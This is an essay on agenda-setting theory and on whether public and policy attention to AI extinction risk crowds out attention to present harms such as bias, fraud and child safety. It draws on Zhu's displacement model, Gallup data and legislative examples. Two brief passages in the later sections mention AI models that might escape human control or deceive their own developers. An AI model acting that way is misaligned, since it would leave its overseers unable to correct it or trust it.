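# Agenda-setting theory and whether attention to AI risks is zero-sum

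## What an agenda is and what "zero-sum" would mean

Agenda-setting theory is the study of how a few problems get attention from the public, the press and lawmakers while most do not. It bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention away from present harms, meaning the bias, deepfakes, fraud, job loss and harm to children that AI already causes. Others think that talk of present harms draws attention away from the risk of a catastrophe, and a third group thinks that attention to both rises together.

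People who say that one concern crowds out another are treating attention as "zero-sum", a term from game theory for a contest in which whatever one player gains, the others lose. The term covers several different claims about attention, and one can be true while another is false. The dispute is over where attention goes, not which risk deserves more of it.

### The media, public and policy agendas

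An agenda is the set of problems that a group or institution is attending to at a given time, ranked by how much attention each one gets. The term does not imply a hidden plan. McCombs, one of the field's founders, describes a news organisation's agenda in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* as the result of many daily decisions by journalists and their supervisors. An issue's salience is how prominent or important it is to an audience at a given time.

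The media agenda consists of the issues prominent in the news. Researchers usually measure it by counting stories over a week, a month or a year, and some count only the stories in prominent places. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, counted reports on the front page of The New York Times and on the evening newscasts of three American networks. Researchers can also measure column inches or minutes of air time. All of these measures depend on how the researcher sorts the stories. For example, an article about scam calls that use cloned voices could go under AI, fraud or the elderly.

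The public agenda consists of the issues prominent in citizens' minds. The standard measure in the United States is a question from the polling company Gallup: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living. The category nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in April and below that in every other month from January to July. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment, but only 1% of the July answers were in that category.

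Some Americans do worry about the technology. Gallup reported in September 2026 that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). A person can worry about something and still not think of it when an interviewer asks for the country's chief problem. The wording of the question matters for other issues too. Only 4% of adults volunteered healthcare in July, yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that healthcare was among voters' top priorities before the November elections, along with the economy and the Iran war. Part of that gap may come from the months between the polls, or from differences between voters and all adults. Even so, worry, stated priorities and top-of-mind salience are different measurements, and evidence about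 one does not automatically apply to the others.

The political scientist John Kingdon defined the policy agenda as the subjects receiving serious attention from officials and the people outside government who work closely with them. Researchers tend to measure it by counting legislative hearings and bills. Zhu preferred budgets, arguing that scarce resources force a government to rank issues. Holding a hearing is far easier than passing a law or funding a programme, so an issue may look well established by one measure and barely present by another.

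In the late 1960s, the three agendas moved together on crime in the United States. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, plotted press coverage of crime, the proportion of Americans who named crime as the most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime and justice. All three rose at once, during a period of major disorders in American cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues treat the episode as an example of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. They could not say which of the three was the primary cause.

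They do say that a window had opened, an idea borrowed from Kingdon. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political conditions coincide and action becomes possible. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. According to *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of Swiss flood management, such an event becomes more focal the wider the public it reaches through the media or political discussion.

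### From Chapel Hill to carrying capacity

Empirical work on agendas began with a small study in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. During the 1968 presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters there to name the most important issues of the day. They ranked five campaign issues by the voters' answers and by their prominence in the newspapers, network television news and news magazines available in the town. The two rankings matched closely, and McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*.

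More than 300 studies followed. McCombs reports that most comparisons of the two agendas find correlations of +.50 or more, where +1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was +.78 between American news magazines and Gallup's answers across the 1960s, but only +.39 for a 1986 mayoral election in Machida, a city near Tokyo. Correlation alone cannot show that the press influences the public, but the later work includes laboratory experiments and repeated surveys of the same people, which are better suited to showing cause. Relentless coverage of the Clinton-Lewinsky scandal, however, did not set the public's agenda. McCombs attributes this to citizens judging the story irrelevant to how the president governed. Heavy news coverage of an AI risk therefore does not prove that the public considers the risk important.

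The early studies compared rankings of issues, and in a ranking one issue can move up only if another moves down. Zhu noticed that researchers had built an unstated zero-sum assumption into their method, and turned that assumption into an explicit model.

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) gave a sociological reason why issues might really compete. It treated public attention as scarce, with problems competing for it in many arenas: the news and entertainment media, branches of government, research communities, religious organisations, professional societies and campaigning groups. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many issues it can attend to at once. On this account, a problem's size does not by itself determine whether it gets attention.

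Some of the limits are easy to see. When Zhu wrote, an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes excluding advertisements and had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times regularly carried seven or eight. Ordinary people have room for fewer issues. Even when surveys let them name as many as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya* (Onono, Rutherford and colleagues, 2020) lists what runs short in other places. Parliamentary health committees lack time, staff and budget, and acting hurts them politically. Reporters need credit with their editors. Members of the public run out of money, time and "surplus compassion", Hilgartner and Bosk's phrase for the concern people have left after attending to the problems that affect their own lives.

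Whether these capacities can grow is debatable. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* found that blogs offered more capacity than the traditional arenas. Zhu had earlier considered whether 24-hour cable news increased capacity and was sceptical, because the channels added a great deal of material but there was little evidence that they added issues, and the audience still had the same number of hours in the day.

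Onono and colleagues conclude that a fixed capacity makes attention a zero-sum game. That conclusion is premature for the AI dispute, because a limit on the number of issues does not determine which issue is displaced. An extra story about extinction might push out a story about biased hiring software or one about immigration. Hilgartner and Bosk also described how feedback between linked arenas can increase attention to a problem. For instance, a hearing may produce news coverage that leads to another hearing.

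What counts as a single problem is a further complication. *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* summarizes the model as having two levels of competition: different problems compete for a place, and different framings of one problem compete for authority over it. Extinction and bias could be two problems that each need a place, or two descriptions of one problem called AI. In the second case, they may win a place together and then compete over what it is for.

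### Three claims under one word

Suppose a group of newspapers printed 100 stories on AI risks last year, 80 on present harms and 20 on catastrophic risk, which is the possibility of very large-scale damage from advanced AI, up to human extinction. This year the same newspapers print 300 stories, 180 on present harms and 120 on catastrophic risk.

The share of coverage given to present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%. Someone who says that attention is zero-sum may mean only that the shares of a whole must add up to 100%, so a larger share for one issue leaves a smaller share for the rest. This is true by arithmetic whether coverage is growing or collapsing, so we can't infer from it how editors or readers behave. It also applies only to figures that are shares of a whole. Gallup's are not, because respondents may name more than one problem. The July 2026 answers add up to 133%, and the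 January answers to 140%. One problem can gain in such a poll without any other losing.

A stronger zero-sum claim is that when the level of one issue, meaning its absolute number of stories, rises, the level of another falls. That is false in this example, where stories on present harms rose from 80 to 180. It would have to be true if the newspapers had kept to 100 stories on AI risks, since every additional story on catastrophe would then have removed one on present harms. Moving from the claim about shares to the claim about levels therefore requires a fixed total, which is not a safe assumption for a young and growing subject such as AI.

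The claim that matters most to the dispute is about what would have happened without the rise in catastrophic-risk coverage. Suppose newspapers printed 180 stories on present harms, more than double the earlier number. If a run of deepfake scandals was already driving up that coverage, and the newspapers would have printed 240 such stories without the extra ones on catastrophic risk, then the catastrophic coverage displaced 60 stories, even though present-harm coverage rose. If they would have printed only 120, the catastrophic coverage brought in 60 stories on present harms, which is spillover. The printed stories are the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which happened. In symbols, if P is the number of present-harm stories and P₀ the number there would have been without the rise in the other concern, then P₀ − P measures displacement when it is positive and spillover when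 it is negative.

In the first of these imagined histories, without the additional coverage of catastrophe, there would have been 240 stories on present harms and the old 20 on catastrophic risk, or 260 in all, compared with the 300 that appeared. The 100 extra stories on catastrophe displaced 60 on present harms but still increased the total coverage of AI risks by 40. So the claim that extinction talk takes attention from present harms and the claim that it increases the attention AI gets as a whole can both be true of the same newspapers.

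COVID-19 is a real case of the same difficulty. Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, compared attention to HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease in 2019 and 2020, using indicators such as news stories, clinical trials and aid money. The pandemic was as likely as any event to crowd out other health problems, yet changes in the indicators for these diseases ranged from a 21% fall to a 41% rise. That is good evidence against the claim that levels of attention must fall. It is weaker evidence on displacement, because the comparison is with the year before, not with a 2020 without the pandemic. Research on Alzheimer's disease, for example, might have grown even faster without it.

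Researchers cannot observe P₀ directly, so they have to estimate it, either by experiment or by finding occasions when one concern rose for reasons unrelated to the other. Two concerns rising together doesn't show that either raised the other, since a powerful new AI model could increase alarm about both jobs and extinction on the same day.

### The three positions and where they part

The displacement position is that more attention to one AI concern leaves the others with less than they would have had. The spillover position is that it leaves them with more. The third position is that the effect depends on the stage of policymaking. Attention to one concern may increase attention to the others while AI still gets little notice, but reduce it once lawmakers have to choose which bill to write and pass.

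These positions lead to different expectations on five points. The first is worry, and whether a person who becomes more afraid of extinction becomes less afraid of losing a job. The second is news coverage and public interest, which might move from one AI risk to the next or spread across them. The third is how policymakers frame AI. A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects what the problem is and which remedies fit it, and a legislator who sees AI as a matter of national security may or may not still see it as a matter of consumer protection. The fourth is legislative time, where displacement looks most plausible in advance because floor time, the hours a chamber has for debating and voting on bills, is short. The fifth is the policy window. If a scandal over chatbots and children makes a law possible, rules on catastrophic risk may pass with it, or they may have to wait for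 a separate scandal about that risk.

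## The case that AI concerns displace one another

The argument that AI concerns displace one another took shape in 2023, after a burst of publicity about extinction. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their biggest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI scientists and company executives signed it. Researchers working on AI's present harms objected almost at once.

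Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave a speech in Berlin in June 2023. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported that she suspected an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and AI-powered phone scanning to threats that might never arrive. The same month, Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, complained that a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made the more limited claim that playing down existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important shifts money and legislative attention. On this view, the harm comes from ranking the risks, so warning of extinction without belittling bias might cause none.

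Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected to doomsday talk for two reasons that don't depend on attention being scarce. It said the image of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. For example, a legislature could hold twice as many hearings on AI and still invite an executive instead of a civil-rights lawyer.

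Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned complaints like these into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk about extinction has four effects: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer the public conversation to future risks, and politicians write bills about future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

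Swoboda and colleagues found both premises largely unsupported. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT led to the investment, which then led to the alarm, than that the alarm led to the investment. They also pointed out that the argument assumes a zero-sum relation between regulating present and future harms, although they allowed that some trade-offs may exist. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, have made objections similar to those of critics outside the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction benefits AI companies.

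### Finite attention

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a reason for the zero-sum assumption in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also finite, and it gathers on a few subjects because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Focusing on a danger as severe as extinction could then distort public understanding, research funding and regulation. Officials thinking about superintelligence may also write rules that fit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might make a rogue system less likely but could hinder transparency or help a monopoly.

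Some parts of this account are stronger than others. Limits on money and time could hurt many subjects besides AI's present harms, and Richards and colleagues themselves named climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among those that might suffer. Imitation explains why attention bunches, but it could bunch on AI as a whole. Richards and colleagues granted that talk of rogue AI at least draws officials and the public to AI safety. Their point about badly fitting rules is the most specific to AI, and it would hold even for a legislature with unlimited time.

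They also claimed that putting extinction first may weaken work on known risks, but that "The converse is not true." Scarce attention can't explain this asymmetry, since a committee that spends an hour on biased hiring software has an hour less for rogue AI. A better reason is that work on present problems can also help with future ones. Teaching people to recognise AI-assisted manipulation, for instance, protects them from today's scammers and might help against a superintelligent manipulator. Anyone who doubts that ordinary safeguards would contain a superintelligent system has little reason to accept the asymmetry.

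The argument has changed little since. An essay in the science magazine Undark said that society can in theory attend to both present harms and future catastrophes, but that money and attention are finite in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) added that few people oppose protecting humanity's survival, so a focus on it can look neutral while directing attention to imagined catastrophes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists among the consequences that people come to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. Psychological claims like this can be tested by experiment, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have done so for worry about AI risks.

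In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies are in effect telling people to look elsewhere while environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers continue, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). That September, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and military AI while executives get rich.

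O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, offered the most evidence. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which placed its strongest requirements on developers of the largest models, and to a British government taskforce whose mandate centred on extreme risks. He acknowledged that the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination. His evidence therefore concerns which parts of the rules were strongest, and does not establish whether workers would have been better protected if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

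O'Sullivan's argument is stronger for research. Philanthropists who worry about superintelligence have put a lot of money into AI safety, and he argued that young researchers follow money and prestige. Each researcher has only one career and so does face a trade-off. But no area of the field has to shrink if the money also attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI.

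### The argument in reverse

People who worry about catastrophe have the opposite complaint. The philosopher Huw Price thought *Nature*'s editors and others wanted to push catastrophic risk aside or into the distant future. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares dismissing extinction risk to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail.

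Most of that is an argument about which risks deserve attention. But Price had also identified a way one concern could displace another without crowding it out, which was that critics were asking for this to happen. The title of the Nature editorial tells readers to stop discussing one risk because another exists. Price thought this choice was unnecessary. He wanted regulators to deal with both risks, and compared focusing on only one to tying one hand behind one's back.

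Governments did start paying somewhat less attention to extinction risk. International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but policymakers shifted away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the change, arguing that because resources were increasingly limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. This argument rested partly on the belief that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which is now out of date. Someone who fears a catastrophe could cite the Paris summit as an example of displacement. However, the summit's programme shows only that extinction risk received less attention, and a government might drop the subject for other reasons, such as to attract investment.

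By 2026 the worry had reached electoral politics. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* raises the possibility that safety will drop out of populist campaigns against the AI industry. In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates had been at odds with progressives who gave existential risk little weight. But according to the same article, populism may be the only way for existential risk to get attention at all. If so, catastrophic risk might not be displaced but instead gain a small part in a campaign that would otherwise not have mentioned it.

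Joint protests have produced the same friction. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a British march in February organised by Pause AI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, came away feeling that he had joined a general protest against big technology companies, and he did not want to support one. One marcher's impression is weak evidence, but it is an example of rival framings competing within a single cause.

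### Zhu's equation

These writers mostly assert displacement. Zhu tried to measure it, though for issues unrelated to AI. Most studies that followed an issue over time looked at it alone. Zhu included rival issues because he found, in a preliminary test on three issues, that studying an issue alone overstated the effect of news coverage by 30% to 78%.

His model predicts how public concern about an issue will change from one period to the next:

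ΔP = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

P is the percentage of the public who name the issue as the most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that percentage. M is the amount of news coverage the issue receives. Q is the percentage who name a rival issue, and N is the amount of coverage that rival receives. Σ sums the products over all the rivals, and the researcher estimates b and c from the data. The variables on the right-hand side are measured in the previous period, so the coverage precedes the change in opinion.

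Zhu called the first term recruitment, in which coverage of an issue wins over people who had been concerned about something else. The second term is defection, in which coverage of rival issues draws those concerned about the original issue away. Both terms multiply coverage by existing concern, because coverage of one issue cannot draw people from another that nobody cares about.

Suppose that 10% of the public name extinction from AI as the main problem and 20% name AI's present harms. Suppose also that one week has 30 news stories about extinction and 20 about present harms, and that b and c are both 0.005. Extinction gains 0.005 × 30 × 20 = 3 percentage points from present harms and loses 0.005 × 20 × 10 = 1 point to them. The net shift of 2 points raises extinction to 12% and lowers present harms to 18%.

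If coverage stays the same, the shift slows until extinction has 18% and present harms have 12%. At that point, 1.8 points move in each direction every week, so the two shares stop changing. Concern has settled in the same 3 to 2 ratio as the coverage. The two shares add up to 30% throughout. Doubling all the coverage would make concern settle sooner, but it would not bring in anyone new, because the equation has only two issues and people can only move between them.

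The zero in "zero-sum" comes from the algebra. The rival issue's equation has the same two terms with their signs reversed, so when the issues share their coefficients, the gains and losses must cancel. Fitting such a model therefore cannot show that the total is constant. The data can, however, determine the signs of the coefficients. A positive estimate means that coverage of one issue takes people from the other, as the displacement position requires, while a negative estimate means that the coverage sends people to the other issue.

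### The deficit, the Gulf and the recession

Zhu tested the model on the three problems that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the economic recession. He compared 48 weeks of front-page and network news coverage with public concern in 16 national polls. Coverage of each issue could draw public concern away from either of the other two, giving six possible effects.

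| Coverage of | Concern it might draw from | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | about 0.53 | Took attention from the war |
| War | Deficit | about 0.47 | Took attention from the deficit |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.103 | Raised concern about the recession |
| War | Recession | −0.110 | Raised concern about the recession |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.045 | Not statistically significant |
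| Recession | War | positive | Not statistically significant |

(These estimates are on a different scale from the 0.005 in the invented example, so only their signs and relative sizes matter here.)

As the theory predicted, war news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and deficit news drew people away from the war around the federal government shutdown that October. War news drew people from the deficit again when the American-led forces built up and fighting became imminent.

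The recession did not fit the pattern of displacement, because news about the deficit or the war increased public concern about it. Zhu attributed this spillover from one issue to another to reporters, who often speculated in those stories about the damage to the economy. The spillover did not increase total concern, though. In the equations, the recession gained people whom the deficit and the war lost, so a story about the deficit could leave fewer people naming the deficit.

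Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships matched the prediction. Two of those four were not statistically significant, however, and the four significant results were evenly split between the predicted direction and the opposite one. He defended counting the two nonsignificant results because both had the expected sign and one was fairly large, though very uncertain.

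Zhu's model assumed that people moved only among the three issues, which he called unrealistic because they made up only about 40% of the answers in the polls. He also had only totals for the whole public, and these can show concern about the war falling and concern about the deficit rising even if no individual switched. He asked for data on individuals to rule that out. He had only 16 polls for 48 weeks, so he filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between polls. Many of his weekly observations are therefore not independent evidence, and the results are probably less certain than his standard errors suggest.

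The wording of the polls also matters. Pew Research Center's *Gulf Still Top Story* (1990) reports that 62% of Americans were following the Gulf crisis very closely in November 1990, in the middle of the period Zhu studied. That was about the same as in each of the previous three months, although interest in news about the economy and the elections had risen markedly. People can follow several stories closely, but Zhu's polls asked for the most important problem, and a question like that will tend to make issues appear to displace one another.

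### Sixty years of Gallup answers

A test of three issues over ten months is small. Peng and Zhu returned to the question in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022), using Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020. They treated the public agenda as an ecosystem in which two issues may compete (one rises as the other falls), cooperate (both rise and fall together) or coexist. Their main statistical technique estimates how closely two series move together and allows that estimate to vary over time.

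Peng and Zhu (2022) found the agenda "essentially competitive". The balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the six decades, even as cable news and the internet arrived, so the growth in outlets does not appear to have eased the competition for people's concern. *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, published by CCR, the Hong Kong research centre that Zhu directs, discusses the finding alongside two earlier studies of social media. The first, in 2013, also found competition between issues, and the second, a year later, added cooperation to the model.

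This Gallup evidence is the best support for the displacement position as a general rule about public opinion, but the measure limits what it can show. When several issues share a fixed total, some must fall when others rise. If k issues vary by equal amounts, the average correlation between pairs must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three issues and about −0.11 for ten. Gallup's total is not quite fixed, but some of the apparent competition would still occur even if no issue took attention from a particular rival. Two issues that move in opposite directions may also be responding to separate events. For example, a recession can raise concern about jobs in the same year that a ceasefire lowers concern about a war.

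Peng and Zhu also found that competition was more likely between issues that involve materialist values, meaning economic and physical security. Cooperation was more likely between issues that involve postmaterialist values, such as self-expression, rights and quality of life.

### When the issues are parts of one subject

The model predicts something different for extinction, bias and AI-driven job loss because they are parts of one subject, whereas the deficit and the Gulf were separate national problems. In the model, the number of people an issue gains from a rival depends on how many people name that rival. So few Americans name AI in Gallup's polls that concern about extinction could draw hardly anyone away from concern about AI's present harms. Nearly everyone it could gain currently names some other national problem.

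The invented example can be extended to let people outside the two groups join them. Extinction had 10% and present harms had 20%, so the other 70% of the public named problems unrelated to AI. Suppose AI stories also draw people from that group, at a fifth of the earlier rate (0.001), and ignore any movement the other way. Extinction gains a further 0.001 × 30 × 70 = 2.1 points and present harms gain 0.001 × 20 × 70 = 1.4. Present harms still lose 2 points to extinction, but they fall only from 20% to 19.4%, while concern about AI as a whole rises from 30% to 33.5%. At a rate of 0.002, present harms would rise to 20.8% despite losing the same 2 points to extinction.

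Related issues may also not compete with one another. Zhu himself cited research on news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that these topics either reinforced one another or had no effect. AI concerns seem more like these illnesses, which share reporters, experts and readers, than like a war and a budget deficit. The recession result suggests how one AI concern might reinforce another, since a story about superintelligence may well mention jobs.

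Peng and Zhu's distinction between kinds of value gives a rougher guide. Job loss, fraud and extinction all threaten economic or physical security, so concerns about them might compete. Bias and privacy are closer to the postmaterialist group, so concerns about them might rise together. By this reasoning, extinction and unemployment would compete most strongly. But the complaint that Whittaker and others made in 2023 was largely about extinction and bias, which belong to different groups, and the finding gives no clear prediction for that pairing. The inference also deserves little weight because the finding is about national problems, while these concerns are parts of one problem.

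Displacement is more plausible where AI has a fixed allotment, such as at a newspaper with one AI reporter, a foundation with a set budget for AI grants, or a committee that will hold only one hearing on AI this session. Time or money spent on extinction there leaves less for bias. Buolamwini, and Richards and colleagues, had such institutions in mind when they wrote about legislation and funding. Zhu's polls and Gallup's measure the public's concerns, so even their strongest results cannot show how a committee would divide its hearing.

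## The case that attention to one AI concern raises the others

People who hold the spillover position can accept that attention is finite, because they think AI can gain attention at the expense of other subjects. If a newspaper gives AI an extra page, that page may come out of its coverage of immigration or sport, leaving room for more coverage of both present harms and catastrophic risk. Public concern about AI can grow in the same way, since few Americans yet name AI as the country's main problem.

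Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs mostly about AI and fears that it could cause extinction, argued in 2025 that people should generally assume that claims that one concern distracts from another are false. He thought that people who learn of a new reason to fear something don't usually become less afraid of its other dangers, and may become more afraid of them. He allowed for exceptions. Politicians can sometimes attend to only one concern, money for reducing risks may come from a fixed pool, and hostile critics who hear five arguments may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. But he thought that most measures against either extinction or everyday harms help with the other or make no difference to it.

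Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the larger claims about AI, once believed the distraction argument but has said publicly that he was wrong. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy, and concluded that neither had happened. One of his examples was President Biden's 2023 executive order. He thought campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had benefited from each other in that case, although they were generally unwilling to work together. O'Sullivan took the same order as a sign of displacement, and nobody knows what it would have contained if only one camp had existed.

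Proponents of the spillover position must explain how attention spreads from one concern to another. They point to the concerns' shared object, AI, to remedies and institutions that serve more than one concern, and to the influence of precedent.

### A shared object

A parent who reads that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm may ask who tested it before its release. The same question applies to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, describes a similar effect in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. He says concern for children brought safety into a conversation about AI that had been about winning a race against China.

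The article also reports that 90% of the American public want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector. This agreement doesn't show that the issue is salient to voters, but it does suggest that politicians risk little by taking it up, which may matter more to legislators than how often voters raise it.

The best evidence on how related subjects affect each other's news coverage is a 1992 conference paper, cited by Zhu, that tested Hilgartner and Bosk's model. It found that coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing, even though diseases that depend on the same health reporters seem likely to compete for space. Zhu compared the results to biology, where species may compete, have no effect on each other or live in symbiosis, and treated them as exceptions to a zero-sum rule.

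Only the reinforcing cases support spillover, because independence is evidence against both positions. The reinforcement may also be partly due to the choice of diseases. AIDS can spread through sex, and some of its early patients had a rare cancer, so one article could easily be counted under two diseases. Stories about AI overlap in the same way. A story that covers two risks adds to the count for both, even if no reader worries about both as a result.

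The history of AIDS in the American news suggests a slower version of the mechanism. Doctors reported the first cases in mid-1981, but the national media didn't cover the disease heavily until about four years later. Coverage then stayed high for years, partly because the angle kept changing. Coverage of children with AIDS, civil rights and biomedical research rose and fell at different times, and a rise in one made up for a decline in another. Each new angle competed with earlier ones, but it also gave editors a reason to return to a story they might have dropped. A civil-rights campaigner could have complained in a particular month that other angles were displacing civil rights, and still have depended on those angles over several years to keep AIDS in the news.

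*The Semisovereign People* (1960), by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, gives a more general reason to expect spillover. He argued that a political conflict usually starts among a few people and that its outcome depends on how many bystanders join in. The side that is losing in private therefore has a reason to widen the conflict. For example, AI companies and a handful of specialists might disagree over who should check new models. Once parents worried about chatbots and illustrators worried about copyright join the dispute, the companies can no longer settle it quietly.

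Schattschneider's work only partly supports the spillover position, though, because he also wrote about the displacement of conflicts. He argued that a large conflict pushes smaller ones into the background, and that people who can choose which conflict the public has are very powerful. Widening the fight over AI may therefore bring in people who care about something other than what the first participants were fighting about. His theory gives a reason to expect more attention to AI overall, but it doesn't guarantee that every AI concern will get more.

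### Shared remedies

A legislature can deal with more concerns in the same time if one remedy serves several of them. Suppose a committee needs 60 hours to write a law that requires audits of AI models for risks to children, and 50 of those hours go to questions that would arise for any risk, such as which companies the law covers, who may inspect them and what the penalties are. Adding the risk of biological weapons to the same law would take another 10 hours, for a total of 70, while writing a separate law on weapons would take another 60, for a total of 120. A committee with 80 hours could therefore deal with both risks in one law, but it would not have time to write two.

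Common Sense Media tried to get a law of this kind passed in California. According to Transformer, the original version of AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have made developers put their models through a safety audit. Weiss compares this to crash-testing a child's car seat before anyone can sell it. He thinks the habit of asking what harm a product does, and how to stop it, would benefit far more people than just children. Applied broadly, such testing might also catch models that could help make chemical or nuclear weapons, or that could escape human control.

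The bill's failure is less encouraging. Before passing it, legislators weakened it and removed the audit, which had the most to offer people with other concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even that version in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using the products. One bill in one state is a small sample, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. A requirement that serves many concerns also burdens many companies, so more of them have a reason to lobby against it.

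Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, argues that adults are as vulnerable as children to the flattery that makes commercial chatbots persuasive. She would rather regulate how companies design their products than regulate each harm after it appears, because safe design may also prevent harms that nobody has thought of yet. If she is right, making a chatbot less manipulative for children also protects adults. It is much less clear whether this would help with a model that deceives its own developers.

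### Shared institutions

Concern about one problem often leaves behind people and offices that can take up another. If a legislator hires an adviser who understands AI, or a parliament sets up a group on children's safety online, that adviser or group is still there when a different AI problem arises. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains why this could make laws come in clusters. Legislators need time and effort to become temporary experts in a subject, and one who has learned enough to write a law on air pollution already knows much of what is needed to write one on water pollution. Legislators may also handle two problems together because the same tools apply to both, even if they want different results from each.

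DeGolia looked for such clusters in records of American congressional hearings and laws, using each subject's share of the total. In years when energy took up a larger share of hearings, environmental laws tended to make up a larger share of legislation. The correlation was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.40 between energy hearings and energy laws. But environmental hearings and energy laws were almost uncorrelated, at 0.02.

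If AI concerns behaved like energy and the environment, hearings on chatbots and children might lead to laws on catastrophic risk while hearings on catastrophic risk did nothing for children, or the reverse. We can't tell which from the energy and environment figures, but they do suggest that the claim that AI concerns help one another is too general, since one concern can help another without being helped in return.

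DeGolia presents these as simple correlations and does not claim that the hearings caused the laws. The correlations may partly reflect long trends, since two subjects that Congress took up in the same decades will tend to move together even if neither helped the other. The oil shocks of the 1970s, for example, came soon after the rise of the environmental movement. However, measuring attention in shares favours negative correlations, such as the −0.50 between defence hearings and environmental laws, because a larger share for one subject leaves less for the others. This makes the positive correlations more notable.

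Whether attention to one issue raises others may also depend on which committee handles it. DeGolia expected more clustering in committees that cover a wide range of subjects and found tentative support for this, though the Natural Resources Committee was an exception. Among the House committees compared, Energy and Commerce had one of the widest ranges and Armed Services one of the narrowest. On this reasoning, an AI concern is more likely to draw attention to others if it comes before Energy and Commerce, which also deals with consumer protection, than if it comes before Armed Services.

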